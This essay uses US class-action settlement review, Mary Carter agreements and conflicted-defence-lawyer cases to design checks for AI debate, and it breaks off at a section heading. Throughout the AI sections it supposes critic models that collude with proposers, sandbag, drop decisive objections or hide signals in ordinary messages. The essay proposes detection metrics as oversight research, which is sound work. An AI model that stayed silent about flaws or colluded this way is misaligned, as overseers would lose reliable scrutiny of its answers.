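In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of a much larger group, the class, whose members have a similar complaint. Most members never speak to the lawyers, and many do not know about the case. If the two sides settle, members who have not opted out get whatever the deal gives them and usually lose the right to sue over the same complaint. The lawyers can therefore bargain away the claims of people who are not there to object. Federal judges must approve these settlements, and they look for signs of collusion in the terms. An overseer of AI debate could do something similar by checking whether the debaters argued over minor points and dropped the one that mattered.

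### Why both sides may prefer a cheap settlement

A defendant cares how much a settlement costs, but not how the class and its lawyers divide the money. In *Briseño v. Henderson* (2021), Judge Kenneth Lee compared two possible deals.

| | Class receives | Class's lawyers receive | Defendant pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal A | $10 million | $3 million | $13 million |
| Deal B | $7 million | $4 million | $11 million |

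Deal B gives the lawyers $1 million more and saves the defendant $2 million, while class members get $3 million less. The gains and losses add up to zero across the three parties, but the lawyers and the defendant, who negotiate the deal, both gain.

In AI debate, a zero-sum reward rules out a deal like this unless both debaters want something besides reward.

Class members are at greater risk when several law firms have sued on their behalf. A settlement with one firm can end all the other suits, so the defendant can look for the firm that will accept the least. Lawyers call this a reverse auction, because competition pushes the price down. If one firm wants $30 million for the class, another wants $20 million, and a third would accept $8 million plus a $2 million fee, the defendant settles with the third. Even a firm that wanted a better result has a reason to lower its demand, since it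 may earn nothing if a rival settles first.

A developer could create a reverse auction by accident. Suppose five critics review each answer separately, and the developer accepts the answer as soon as one concedes. The proposer then needs to satisfy only the most lenient critic. If each critic has an independent 10% chance of conceding to a flawed answer, the chance that at least one concedes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The developer can prevent this by giving the judge all five critics' objections.

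### Nothing for the class, $800,000 for its lawyers

The Bluetooth case began with 26 lawsuits against Motorola, Plantronics and GN Netcom. Customers complained that the companies advertised hours of talk time for their wireless headsets without warning that long use at high volume could damage hearing. They wanted their money back, between $70 and $150 per headset, but did not claim to have been injured. The companies had sold more than 100 million headsets in the period concerned. A federal panel assigned the suits to one judge, which would have made it harder for the companies to play the law firms off against each other.

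The two sides agreed on these payments:

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Class members | Nothing |
| Four charities that work on hearing loss | $100,000 in total |
| Nine customers who represented the class | Up to $12,000 in total |
| The class's lawyers | Up to $800,000 in fees and $50,000 in costs |

The companies would also spend up to $1.2 million notifying customers and would publish safety information. They had already added new warnings voluntarily before the last round of talks.

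Judge Dale Fischer approved the deal, partly because the customers' case was not strong and they might have won less at trial. Some class members appealed. In *In re Bluetooth Headset Products Liability Litigation* (2011), Judge Michael Hawkins of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set the approval aside. Leaving out the cost of notices, the lawyers' fees made up 83.2% of what the companies were willing to pay, while the court's usual benchmark is 25%. Hawkins listed three warning signs, all of which were present:

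1. The lawyers get a disproportionate share of the money, or the class gets none while its lawyers are well paid.
2. The defendant promises not to contest the lawyers' fees up to an agreed amount, known as a "clear sailing" arrangement. The defendant may be offering this promise in return for a cheaper settlement, and the judge hears no argument against the fees.
3. If the judge reduces the fees, the difference goes back to the defendant instead of to the class, known as a "kicker". Class members then gain nothing by showing that the fees are too high.

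Hawkins called these signs of "possible implicit collusion" and did not find that anyone had meant to cheat the class. A retired judge had mediated the talks, which counted in the deal's favour but did not prove it was fair. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back for Fischer to examine the fees and explain why they were justified.

*Judge Approves Bluetooth Headset Settlement with Slashed Fees* (Mirando and O'Donnell, 2012) reports that Fischer approved the settlement again in July 2012 and cut the fees to nearly $283,000. Class members still received no money. If the kicker remained in force, the companies kept the money cut from the lawyers' fees.

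### A rejected settlement without proof of a scheme

*Briseño* concerned Wesson cooking oil, which its maker, ConAgra, had labelled "100% Natural". Shoppers sued because the oil came from genetically modified crops. ConAgra agreed to pay 15 cents a bottle, and a shopper without receipts could claim for at most 30 bottles, or $4.50. Fewer than 100,000 of the roughly 15 million class members made a claim. The class would receive at most $993,919. Its lawyers would receive $6.85 million in fees and expenses, about 87% of the combined amount.

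The two sides also agreed that ConAgra's promise not to use the label again was worth $27 million. But ConAgra had dropped the label in 2017 and later sold the brand, so Lee called the promise "virtually worthless".

The settlement had all three warning signs. However, the shoppers' lawyers had fought ConAgra for years, and a judge had already certified the class, so the case could proceed on behalf of the whole group. Lee ruled that judges must look for the signs even then. Hard-fought litigation may produce an adequate total payment, but the lawyers can still take too much of it.

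The case went back to Judge Cormac Carney, who had originally approved the deal. In his *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2021), he found no evidence that ConAgra and the lawyers had schemed against the class. Even Todd Henderson, the law professor who objected to the settlement, had not accused them of that. Carney rejected the settlement anyway, because its terms made it too likely that self-interest had influenced the negotiations.

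His best evidence came from documents that Henderson obtained after the appeal. ConAgra had once offered $4 million to the class and $4 million to its lawyers. The lawyers refused, then accepted a deal that cost ConAgra about the same but gave them nearly $7 million. The lawyers replied that the earlier offer paid less per bottle to shoppers without receipts, and that much of the class's $4 million would have gone to charity. Carney thought the difference was too small to matter to an individual shopper.

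A magistrate judge had proposed the fees and the $27 million valuation. Carney at first assumed that the magistrate was considering what was fair to the class, but the magistrate later explained that he proposes whatever terms have "the best chance of being accepted by both sides". A neutral mediator can therefore help two sides reach a deal that harms someone else.

The fees had a reasonable defence, since the lawyers valued their work at about $11.5 million and Carney had doubted that the shoppers would win at trial. Long work on a weak case can produce low payments and high fees without anyone sacrificing the class. The refused offer is stronger evidence of such a sacrifice than the fees alone, because it shows what the lawyers could have obtained instead.

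### The checks in Rule 23(e)

Rule 23(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs these settlements. *Rule 23. Class Actions* (2019) contains the version that took effect in December 2018 and the rule-making committee's explanation of it. The parties must first give the judge enough information to decide whether the settlement is likely to win approval. If it is, the judge has class members notified and holds a hearing. Any member may object.

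The judge may approve a settlement that binds the class only if it is "fair, reasonable, and adequate". The judge must consider how well the lawyers represented the class, whether the two sides negotiated at arm's length, and whether the deal treats class members fairly relative to each other. The judge must also consider whether the class gets enough, given the risks of a trial, how the money will reach people, and the lawyers' fees. The parties have to disclose any side agreements.

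The committee suggests asking how much evidence the lawyers had gathered before they settled and what the class might have won at trial. It also wants the parties to tell the judge about other lawsuits the settlement would end, which could help reveal a reverse auction. Finally, it suggests holding back some of the lawyers' fees until the judge learns how many people made claims. If Carney had done this at the start, ConAgra's theoretical liability of $67.5 million would have mattered less than the actual payments.

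Critics disagree about whether judges are too strict or too lenient. An article in Bloomberg Law Reports, *Did Bluetooth Headsets Further Damage the Class Action Settlement Process* (2011), warned that the new scrutiny might block good deals along with bad ones. *Judges! Stop Deferring to Class-Action Lawyers* criticizes dozens of decisions for relying partly on the lawyers' own opinion that their deal was good. The signs do not automatically defeat a settlement. In *In re Kirsten v. California Pizza Kitchen* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld a settlement after the trial judge applied the *Bluetooth* test.

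### How often judges and objectors stop a settlement

The available figures suggest that courts rarely reject class settlements. An older study by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, found 28 cases in which the parties submitted a settlement before or with the first request to certify the class. Judges approved 24 of the settlements unchanged and the other four with changes. The Center's *Study of Class Action Objector Appeals* (Leary, 2013) identified 171 appeals by objectors in three regions. Objectors won three of the 126 that had ended.

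These numbers do not show how many bad deals got through. Lawyers may avoid submitting a settlement that they expect a judge to reject, and many of the failed appeals ended because the objectors withdrew them. But the numbers do suggest that deals like the one in *Bluetooth* are unusual or mostly go unchallenged. *An Empirical Study of Class Action Settlements and Their Fee Awards* (Fitzpatrick, 2010) found that lawyers received about $5 billion of the $33 billion in 688 federal settlements approved in 2006 and 2007, or 15%. Very large settlements account for much of that money, and lawyers usually take a smaller share of those, so 15% is too low a benchmark for a small case, though 83% or 87% is still far above it.

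Objectors are usually the only people who argue against a settlement in court, because both original sides support it. Some only want to be paid off. They appeal, which delays everyone's money, and then offer to withdraw for a fee. Fitzpatrick (2020), in *Objector Blackmail Update*, argues that these payments never help the class. If the objection is bad, the payment encourages more bad objections, and if it is good, the other class members lose its benefit.

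Fitzpatrick had asked for a complete ban, but the 2018 version of the rule allows such payments if a judge approves them. By April 2020, judges had ruled on six requests and approved four, including $1.9 million for 12 objectors in a case about Takata airbags. Two of the approvals relied on the argument that paying the objectors would get the settlement money to the class sooner. Fitzpatrick compares this to paying a bank robber to return what he stole. A rough count found appeals in 107 class action cases in 2018 and 120 in 2019, although fewer cases settled in 2019. The count is weak evidence about the rule because it included appeals by people other than objectors, but it shows no sign that the rule discouraged objectors from appealing.

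### From settlement terms to debate transcripts

Judges can reject a settlement for its terms without proof that anyone intended to collude. A similar rule would be useful in AI debate, where a developer may be unable to tell whether a critic colluded, sandbagged alone or couldn't find a flaw. The judge has the same problem in all three cases, because nobody has tested the answer properly.

Debaters do not receive legal fees, so the exact signs from *Bluetooth* would not appear. The closest equivalent to a disproportionate fee is a debate in which both sides argue mostly about minor points. A kicker resembles a debate rule that rewards no debater for exposing a flaw, and a developer can find such a rule without reading any transcripts.

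For example, suppose a proposer's paper claims that a new monitor catches 95% of attempts to sabotage software. After reading the paper, a careful judge gives this claim a 90% chance of being right. The critic could raise four objections. An objection's weight is how many percentage points it would take off the judge's confidence if the critic argued it properly and the proposer had a chance to reply.

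| Objection | Judge's confidence after hearing it | Weight | What happened in the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the test programs were also in the training data | 30% | 60 | Neither debater mentioned it |
| All the test programs were in one programming language | 82% | 8 | The critic raised it and the proposer conceded |
| The paper gives no margin of error | 85% | 5 | The critic raised it and the proposer answered |
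| One chart has the wrong label | 88% | 2 | The critic raised it and the proposer conceded |

The debaters never discussed the objection that would have changed the verdict, yet the transcript looks like a fair contest. The critic found three problems, and the proposer admitted two of them. Even if the judge fully counted all three against the claim, it would still seem 75% likely to be right.

An overseer could measure this with

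dropped share = weight of dropped objections / (weight of dropped objections + weight of contested objections).

An objection counts as contested if the critic raises it and pursues it until the proposer answers or concedes. It counts as dropped if the critic never raises it, or withdraws it without a reason the judge can check. Here the dropped share is 60/75, or 80%, although the critic dropped only one of four objections.

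Counting objections without weighing them could make an honest critic look worse than a colluding one. If the critic had argued only about the training data, it would have dropped three of the four objections, but its weighted dropped share would have been 15/75, or 20%. Irving and his co-authors want debaters to follow a single line of argument, so a good critic will often leave out minor objections.

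The dropped share can still be misleading when several objections are equally important. If a critic has five objections of equal weight and time for only one, it must drop 80% of the total weight. The overseer should also compare the heaviest dropped objection with the heaviest contested one. In the monitor example, the dropped objection weighs 60 and the contested one weighs 8. With five equal objections, the two weights are the same.

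### What a judge would need to know

The overseer can't calculate the dropped share from the transcript alone, because the transcript contains only the objections that somebody raised. Carney had a similar problem until Henderson obtained the records of the refused offer. For an AI debate, the list of missing objections could come from the critic's private reasoning, its reviews of similar answers, or a third debater built by another developer. Planted flaws would give the overseer some objections that certainly belong on the list.

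The critic did not raise any of the objections missing from the list, so an incomplete list can only make the dropped share too low. If nobody notices the overlap with the training data, the dropped share in the example falls from 80% to 0%. A high share is a good reason to investigate, but a low share is reassuring only if the people or models who made the list could have found the important objections.

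The judge also needs weights that do not come from the debaters. ConAgra and the shoppers' lawyers valued an almost worthless promise at $27 million, and two debaters could likewise treat a mislabelled chart as a serious concession. To estimate the weights, the developer could show several judges the same paper with different objections and the proposer's replies, then record how much their confidence changed. If two objections raise the same doubt, adding their weights would count that doubt twice, so the judges should also hear all the dropped objections together.

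Weights from a poor judge would be unreliable. If the judge were persuaded by spurious objections, a critic that left them out would look suspicious. Human judges might help, but only on questions they can assess once someone has pointed out the problem.

Finally, the overseer needs to know how much honest debaters drop. They often overlook important evidence, as they did in the short-story debates, so a high dropped share may be common without collusion. The developer could compare the share with that in debates between unrelated models on similar questions, much as a judge can use Fitzpatrick's figures to help decide whether a fee is unusual.

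### Who would object, and what happens next

Notifying class members of a settlement is a weak safeguard when each has little to lose. In *Bluetooth*, 50 people out of millions objected, and in *Briseño* only one did at first. The same lawyer, Theodore Frank of the Center for Class Action Fairness, argued for the objectors in both appeals. In AI debate, a third debater could play a similar role if it were rewarded for finding objections that the other two dropped.

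The problem of paid-off objectors suggests two precautions. The developer should reward the third debater only if its objection still holds after the proposer's reply, so that it earns nothing by causing delay. The third debater should also be unable to withdraw an objection before the judge has considered it. Otherwise the first two debaters might persuade it to drop an objection in return for not mentioning its own flaws elsewhere.

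A court can suggest changes to a class settlement but cannot rewrite it, and must approve or reject it as a whole. A developer, by contrast, can reopen the debate on the dropped objection. In the monitor example, the proposer would have to answer the point about the training data before anyone relied on the paper. If the judge then rejects the paper, the original critic should not get credit for winning, because training would reward it for staying silent.

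If the developer reduced the debaters' reward without reopening the debate, it would repeat the outcome in *Bluetooth*, where the lawyers earned less but the class still got nothing. The judge would still not know whether the monitor worked.

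## Secret settlements that leave a defendant at trial helping the plaintiff

Under a Mary Carter agreement, one defendant settles but stays in the trial, and pays less if the plaintiff wins more from another defendant. The jury sees both defendants contest the claim, even though one of them now wants it to succeed. Some American states ban these agreements, while others allow them if the jury is told. An AI developer can find and remove a similar conflict of interest in the rewards it sets, but neither a ban nor a disclosure rule would address a preference that two debaters share without ever having stated it.

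### How the deal reverses a defendant's interest

Mary Carter agreements are named after *Booth v. Mary Carter Paint Co.*, a case decided by the Florida District Court of Appeals in 1967. J. D. Booth had sued a paint company and four other defendants over his wife's death in a road accident. The lawyer for two of the defendants agreed with Booth's lawyer that those two would pay at most $12,500 between them. In 1973, Florida's highest court called secrecy "the essence" of such deals, because jurors who knew about one would probably weigh the settling defendant's testimony differently.

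Suppose that an injured cyclist sues a driver and the garage that serviced the car's brakes. The jury blames them equally, and each must pay half the damages. Before the trial, the driver secretly settles for $300,000. In return, the cyclist promises to hand over whatever the garage pays above $500,000, until the driver has recovered the full $300,000. If the garage pays R, and R is between $500,000 and $800,000, the driver's final cost is

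$300,000 − (R − $500,000).

| Total damages | Garage pays | Driver pays without the deal | Driver pays with the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| $1,300,000 | $650,000 | $650,000 | $150,000 |
| $1,600,000 | $800,000 | $800,000 | $0 |

Under the deal, each extra dollar of damages above $1 million saves the driver 50 cents, whereas without the deal it would have cost the driver 50 cents. The driver already had a reason to blame the garage, but now also wants the damages to be high and has no reason to argue that the cyclist was partly at fault.

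In the courtroom, the driver's lawyer still sits with the defence, helps choose the jury, questions the cyclist's witnesses as if they were hostile and makes a closing speech.

### Three doctors and a hospital in Texas

The Texas Supreme Court's *Elbaor v. Smith* (1992) involved such a trial. Carole Smith badly injured her ankle in a car crash and was left permanently disabled. She sued several of the doctors and hospitals that had treated her, then settled with three of them before the trial. Dr Syrquin, who had performed the emergency surgery, paid $350,000. Arlington Community Hospital paid $75,000, and Dr Stephens, a plastic surgeon, paid $10. The settlements required all three to take part in the trial. Syrquin and the hospital would get back some or all of their money if Smith won enough from Dr Elbaor, an orthopaedic surgeon who had not settled.

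The settling defendants' lawyers sat at the same table as Elbaor's and argued for Smith. They called her damages "devastating" and "astronomical", drew out testimony that helped her, and dropped their claim that she had contributed to her injury. They told the jury that Elbaor was entirely to blame. Smith's lawyer in turn called Syrquin's conduct "heroic", even though Smith's own experts had testified that he committed malpractice.

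The settlements were disclosed at trial. The judge told prospective jurors to remember, when weighing the testimony, that Syrquin and the hospital could recover money if the verdict was large enough. The judge also gave Elbaor as many chances to reject jurors without giving a reason as Smith and the settling defendants had combined, barred those allies from asking each other's witnesses leading questions, and gave Elbaor the last word on the evidence. The jury set damages at about $2.25 million and found Elbaor 88% responsible and Syrquin 12%.

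The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial, partly because the jury should have considered whether Smith's refusal of antibiotics had contributed to her injury. It also declared Mary Carter agreements void. Justice Raul Gonzalez wrote that the trial judge had applied the recommended safeguards carefully, but that they could not overcome collusion between parties who shared a financial interest.

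Gonzalez also rejected the main argument for the agreements, that they encourage settlement. The agreements settle the claim against one defendant but nearly always guarantee a trial against another, and some let the settling defendant veto any further settlement. They also let the defendant most at fault buy its way out cheaply and leave a less blameworthy one to pay the damages.

### The dissent

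Justice Lloyd Doggett, joined by two colleagues, thought the majority had mistaken the problem, which was secrecy, since nothing had been kept secret in this case. He argued that jurors who know some parties have changed sides can take it into account, and that the contest is still real as long as at least two opponents remain. Co-defendants often blame each other even without such agreements. Doggett also objected that the ruling might stop Syrquin from defending his professional reputation at the new trial unless he gave up his financial stake.

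Doggett's evidence that disclosure had worked was that the jury still held Syrquin 12% responsible. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows what share the jury would have assigned him if Smith's lawyer had attacked him as a real opponent would. Some experts had testified that the ankle was probably beyond saving before Elbaor ever saw it. The 12% is also no evidence about the total damages, which the settling defendants had stopped contesting.

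### Florida bans deals without a reward

Florida required disclosure for 20 years before it, too, changed its rule. In *Dosdourian v. Carsten* (Supreme Court of Florida, 1993), a pedestrian, Richard Carsten, had sued two drivers. One of them, Christine DeMario, settled for the $100,000 limit of her insurance and agreed to remain in the case. She would pay the same amount whatever the jury decided. The jurors, who never learned of the deal, awarded more than $2 million and put 55% of the blame on DeMario, 35% on the other driver, Patricia Dosdourian, and 10% on Carsten.

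Dosdourian complained that DeMario's lawyer had called Carsten blameless, although Carsten was undisputedly jaywalking, and had not cross-examined any of Carsten's witnesses on damages. The Supreme Court of Florida reasoned that a defendant who has settled has no incentive to keep defending the case, and that "simple inaction" can harm a co-defendant. It therefore banned any future agreement that requires a settling defendant to stay in the case, with or without a financial reward for helping the plaintiff. It did not accuse DeMario's lawyer of dishonesty. In Texas, by contrast, Stephens's $10 deal did not count as a Mary Carter agreement, because he had no stake in what Smith won.

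By 1993, Nevada and Wisconsin had also declared such agreements void. Oklahoma made trial judges choose between cancelling the settling defendant's stake and removing that defendant from the case. Arkansas, Kansas, Maryland and Nebraska were among the states that allowed the agreements if the jury knew about them.

Disclosure lets people settle on the terms they want and preserves every defendant's right to be heard. But it can mislead jurors, who may conclude that a defendant settled because the claim was good. The parties often word these agreements to make the remaining defendant look bad. Two of the Florida judges thought that juries should usually learn that a settlement existed but not the amount.

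A ban also has gaps. The Florida Bar describes "litigation loan" agreements, in which the settling defendant leaves the case but can still pay less if the remaining defendants pay more. That defendant no longer poses as an opponent but might still help the plaintiff from outside the case.

### Does disclosure help jurors?

The most relevant experiments concern witnesses in criminal cases who receive something for their testimony. In *Incentives, Lies, and Disclosure* (2017), Robertson and Winkelman asked 440 people to imagine being in jail and having a prosecutor who wanted them to say another inmate had confessed to murder. In the story, some of them had heard a confession and others had not.

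With the smallest offer, a shorter sentence, 75% of those who had heard a confession would testify to hearing one, as would 7% of those who had not. With the largest, immunity plus a few thousand dollars a month, 94% and 20% would. So with the smallest offer, those who had heard a confession were about 11 times as likely to testify as those who had not (75/7), but with the largest they were less than five times as likely (94/20). A juror who knew the size of the offer should give the testimony less than half as much weight when the offer was the largest one.

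Another of their experiments asked 351 people to play witnesses or jurors in a story based on a real bribery trial. Of the witnesses, 51% would lie for the prosecution if their immunity depended on it, and 28% would lie if they had immunity whatever they said. Of the jurors, 25% voted to convict when they heard from no witness with immunity, 44% when they heard from one whose immunity depended on helping the prosecution, and 50% when the immunity was unconditional. Jurors who heard from either witness knew about the immunity, and defence lawyers had argued that the testimony of the witness with conditional immunity was bought.

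The difference between 44% and 50% could easily be chance. But this doesn't prove that jurors ignored the incentive, because with about 70 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a discount of 20 points. Still, removing the incentive cut lying by 23 points, while telling jurors about it had no clear effect, which favours a ban over disclosure.

However, Robertson and Winkelman cite an experiment by Maeder and Pica in which an incentive did affect verdicts, though jurors did not adjust for its size. In another experiment, mock jurors convicted less often when an informant had an incentive, but they treated one year off a 20-year sentence much the same as ten years off. *Juror perceptions of incentivized informant testimony* (Shaw, Lynch and Scurich, 2024) describes the research as limited. Jurors might also be more suspicious of a defendant's lawyer who openly helps the plaintiff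 than of a witness.

Disclosure might also change how the person with the incentive behaves. Robertson and Winkelman found that reminding witnesses that the jury would learn of their deal did not change how many would lie. In an earlier study by Cain and colleagues, advisers who had to reveal a conflict of interest gave more biased advice, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning.

### A critic's rewards outside the debate

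Texas judges looked for a financial stake held by someone who was still posing as an opponent. A debater could have such a stake even when the debate itself has a zero-sum reward. Suppose that a critic reviews some software and must later build on it. It earns +1 if it exposes a flaw and the judge rejects the software, and −1 if the judge accepts it. But accepted software also saves the critic work on its next task, which raises its reward there by b. Staying silent about a flaw is then worth b − 1, and exposing it is worth 1, so silence pays better if

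b > 2.

Unlike v in the earlier payoff example, b is part of the reward, so training that counts both tasks will teach the critic to stay silent. Looking for forgone reward would not reveal this, because the silent critic gets as much reward as it can.

A developer therefore needs to know each debater's full reward, its other tasks and any contact it has had outside the transcript.

| Fact | What the developer can record | What it might reveal |
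|---|---|---|
| Reward for the debate | The formula for each role | A bonus that both debaters receive |
| Other tasks | Every reward that depends on the judge's verdict | A critic that gains when an answer passes |
| Outside contact | Shared files, saved memories and messages | An arrangement made before the debate |
| Shared preference | Nothing, unless a debater states it | Nothing reliable |

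Elbaor knew about the agreements against him and had good reason to object. In AI debate, the developer can check rewards without an informer, because its own software calculates them. Outside contact is harder to check, because agents can hide signals in ordinary messages, as the colluding blackjack players did.

### Warning the judge or removing the conflict

Disclosure to the judge has a limited benefit even if the judge uses it perfectly. Suppose that 20% of answers are flawed, and that a critic trying to win exposes 80% of the flaws and never objects to a sound answer. If it stays silent, the chance that the answer is flawed falls to

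(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 5%.

If the critic has a reason to keep quiet and exposes only 10% of flaws, the chance that the answer is flawed is about 18% after the critic raises no objection. Disclosing that reason can stop the judge from trusting the answer too much, but the judge still doesn't hear the missing objection and knows little more than it did at the start.

A real judge may do worse. According to Robertson and Winkelman, a New Jersey instruction meant to make jurors careful about eyewitnesses lowered their trust in both good and bad testimony. A developer could check whether the disclosure affects an AI judge the same way by having it decide the same debates with and without the disclosure, using debates about answers people have already checked. A useful disclosure would make the judge accept fewer flawed answers without rejecting many more sound ones.

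Oklahoma's approach, which is to cancel the defendant's stake or remove the defendant, suits AI debate better. The developer can stop rewarding the critic for later work on the same software, or give the review to a critic that will never use that software. Either change gives the judge a critic with a reason to object. The developer can also record the conflict for its own staff, who can decide what to do about it better than a weak judge can.

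When a court declares a Mary Carter agreement void, the settling defendant can't rely on the courts to get its money back. This sanction wouldn't work on AI debaters that stay silent because each expects the other to do the same, since they have no promise to enforce.

### Preferences that nobody wrote down

DeMario's case is closer to this problem than Syrquin's, because she gained nothing from a large verdict but had no reason to resist one. But she had still signed an agreement that Dosdourian's lawyer could show to a judge. Two copies of a model that both prefer to leave a certain kind of flaw hidden may have made no agreement. The developer could publish every reward and message and still not disclose the preference, because it would not know the preference existed.

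Full records can still help narrow down why a critic stayed silent. Suppose a critic misses 30% of planted flaws in software that it will later use, and 10% in similar software that it won't. The later task probably accounts for the difference, and the developer can remove that task. If the critic misses 30% in both, the later task is not the cause, and the developer would have to turn to the tests for sandbagging.

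## Cuyler v. Sullivan and defence lawyers with divided loyalties

When a convicted person complains that their lawyer did not really try, the transcript doesn't show what another lawyer would have done, so American judges have to imagine how the trial would have gone with a more capable or more loyal lawyer. In AI debate, a developer could run that comparison by replacing the critic, keeping the same proposer and judge, and repeating the debate many times.

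### How bad a defence has to be

The US Constitution gives criminal defendants a right to a lawyer, and courts interpret this as a right to effective help. The Supreme Court set the general test in *Strickland v. Washington* (1984). A defendant must show that the lawyer's work was unreasonable by professional standards and that there is a reasonable probability of a different result without the errors. That probability can be below 50%, but it must be high enough to undermine confidence in the outcome.

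Washington had pleaded guilty to three murders in Florida. Before sentencing, his lawyer spoke to Washington's wife and mother by telephone but did not look for other character witnesses or request a psychiatric examination. The judge sentenced Washington to death. Fourteen friends, neighbours and relatives later swore they would have testified for him. The Court held that the lawyer had made a reasonable choice. Washington had already told the judge about his stress and accepted responsibility, and offering more evidence would have let prosecutors cross-examine him and present psychiatric evidence of their own. The Court also thought the missing evidence would hardly have affected the sentence.

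Judges must presume that a lawyer's decisions were reasonable, partly because any tactic can look like a mistake once it has failed. The Court also feared that close scrutiny would lead to a second trial, this time of the lawyer, after every unsuccessful defence.

On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court said in *United States v. Cronic* (1984) that judges should presume harm, without looking for specific errors, if the defendant had no lawyer at a critical stage or if the lawyer "entirely fails to subject the prosecution's case to meaningful adversarial testing". Cronic's case did not qualify, although prosecutors had spent four and a half years investigating a $9.4 million cheque fraud and the trial court gave a young property lawyer 25 days to prepare for his first jury trial. The lawyer presented no defence evidence, but he questioned the prosecution's witnesses and established that Cronic's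 company was a real business and that no document showed Cronic controlling it. The Court sent the case back so that Cronic could try to identify specific errors.

The equivalent in AI debate would be to flag every debate in which the critic offers no opposition. The Court also advised that lawyers with no real defence to offer should not invent one, but must still make the prosecution prove its case if it goes to trial. An honest critic that sees no flaw could likewise ask the proposer to justify the steps that matter most.

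### One pair of lawyers for three defendants

*Cuyler v. Sullivan* (1980) concerned lawyers who had a reason to hold back. Prosecutors in Philadelphia charged John Sullivan, Gregory Carchidi and Anthony DiPasquale with murdering a union official and his companion. Two lawyers, Fred DiBona and Charles Peruto, defended all three. Sullivan could not afford his own lawyer, and neither he nor his family paid these two. Sullivan's trial came first, and the evidence was circumstantial and came mostly from a janitor. The defence called no witnesses. The jury convicted Sullivan, and he received a life sentence. The other two won acquittals at separate trials.

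The lawyers later gave different accounts of why they had called no witnesses. DiBona said he had encouraged Sullivan to testify, while Peruto said he had not wanted to expose the defence witnesses before the other two trials.

The U.S. Supreme Court decided that sharing a lawyer is not enough to overturn a conviction, since defendants sometimes benefit from a common defence. A defendant who did not object at trial must show that an actual conflict of interest "adversely affected his lawyer's performance". But the defendant does not have to show that the verdict might have changed, because the effect of divided loyalty is hard to measure.

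| Test | What the defendant must show about the lawyer | Must the result have been in doubt? |
|---|---|---|
| *Strickland* | Unreasonably poor work | Yes |
| *Cuyler* | A conflict of interest that made the work worse | No |
| *Cronic* | No lawyer at a critical stage, or no real opposition at all | No |

Justice Thurgood Marshall thought an actual conflict should be enough. He called it "incurably speculative" to ask how a lawyer would have behaved with only one client. The harm usually comes from what the lawyer did not do, which may leave no trace in the record, and few lawyers will admit they sacrificed a client's interests.

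Peruto did admit it. In *Sullivan v. Cuyler* (1983), Judge Aldisert of the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered four things the lawyers had not done. He accepted that three were tactical choices, meant to take advantage of a weak prosecution case. The fourth was not calling Carchidi. The janitor had testified that, after hearing noises like firecrackers, Carchidi told him, "Get out of the building and don't say nothing." Carchidi was willing to testify that he had said only, "Let's get the hell out of here." Peruto testified that he would have wanted this evidence if he had not also been representing Carchidi, but that it could have incriminated Carchidi. The court upheld an order that the state release Sullivan or retry him.

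The state had argued that an independent lawyer would also have told Carchidi not to testify. Aldisert replied that this argument concerned whether the conflict changed the outcome, which Sullivan did not have to prove. Another judge, Arlin Adams, found the state's point more persuasive, since Carchidi had not testified even at his own trial. Adams also warned that after more than 16 years, witnesses disappear or forget.

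### Was another strategy possible?

Later courts often look for a plausible alternative strategy that the lawyer passed over because of a conflicting loyalty. In *Mickens v. Taylor* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of Walter Mickens, whom Bryan Saunders had defended on a charge of murdering Timothy Hall. Saunders had been representing Hall on other charges when Hall died. The judge closed Hall's case and three days later appointed Saunders to defend Mickens. Saunders told neither Mickens nor his fellow defence lawyer that he had represented Hall. Mickens's later lawyers learned of it only because a clerk gave them Hall's file by mistake.

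Mickens argued that the judge should have asked about the conflict, and that the failure to do so should make his conviction easier to overturn. The Court held, by five votes to four, that he still had to show that the conflict had affected his defence. It reasoned that a judge's failure to ask does not make such an effect more likely. It treated cases differently when the lawyer objects to representing clients with conflicting interests and the judge does nothing about it. *Off the Beaten Path* (2003) criticises the majority's reading of earlier law as tenuous.

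Justice Anthony Kennedy explained why the strategies Saunders passed over did not help Mickens. Saunders could have argued that Hall had consented to sex, which could have ruled out the death penalty, but Mickens insisted on testifying that he had never met Hall. Saunders could also have attacked Hall's character at the sentencing, but he thought this would backfire, and so did the other defence lawyer, who had never represented Hall. That comparison is useful because the other lawyer faced the same choice without the same conflict.

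Justice John Paul Stevens replied that Mickens might have told the truth to a lawyer he had reason to trust. If so, the consent defence was unavailable partly because Saunders had been his lawyer from the start. Replacing a lawyer late in a case may therefore fail to undo the harm already done.

In a similar recent murder case, Arthur Gutkin defended John Taylor while also representing an informant who said that Taylor had confessed. Gutkin left the informant's case a week before Taylor's trial. In *John Junior Taylor v. Superintendent Dallas SCI* (2024), Judge Roth rejected Taylor's claim because Gutkin had questioned the informant vigorously and Taylor could not identify anything useful that Gutkin had held back. Neither side had called Gutkin to testify at the hearing on his conflict. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves agreed that the evidence was too thin, but objected that every court had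 examined only the trial, not the months before it. During those months, a loyal lawyer might have warned Taylor to stop confiding in the informant.

The Supreme Court left open whether the *Cuyler* test covers conflicts of interest that do not come from representing several clients. The Fifth Circuit had already applied the stricter *Strickland* test to such conflicts. Two debaters with a shared preference for hiding flaws would be more like a lawyer with a personal interest than a lawyer with two clients.

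### Why failed claims do not prove good work

*Dreaming of Effective Assistance* reports that most claims under *Strickland* fail because defendants cannot prove that their lawyer's poor work harmed them. A judge may reject a claim for lack of harm without deciding whether the work was poor, so the failed claims do not show that most of the lawyers did well.

Courts can also miss poor work when they defer to a lawyer's strategy. Washington's lawyer felt hopeless about the case and did not investigate further. A lower federal court thought this was wrong, but the Supreme Court treated it as a reasonable strategy. *Dreaming of Effective Assistance* examines three appeals about lawyers who slept during trials. It proposes a test for presuming harm when a lawyer was not functioning at all, but a lawyer who stays awake and holds back is much harder to identify.

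The Court justifies deference to lawyers by saying that good lawyers would handle the same case in different ways. The same caution applies to developers. If a replacement critic makes an argument that the original did not, the original may simply have chosen another approach.

### From a passed-over strategy to forgone reward

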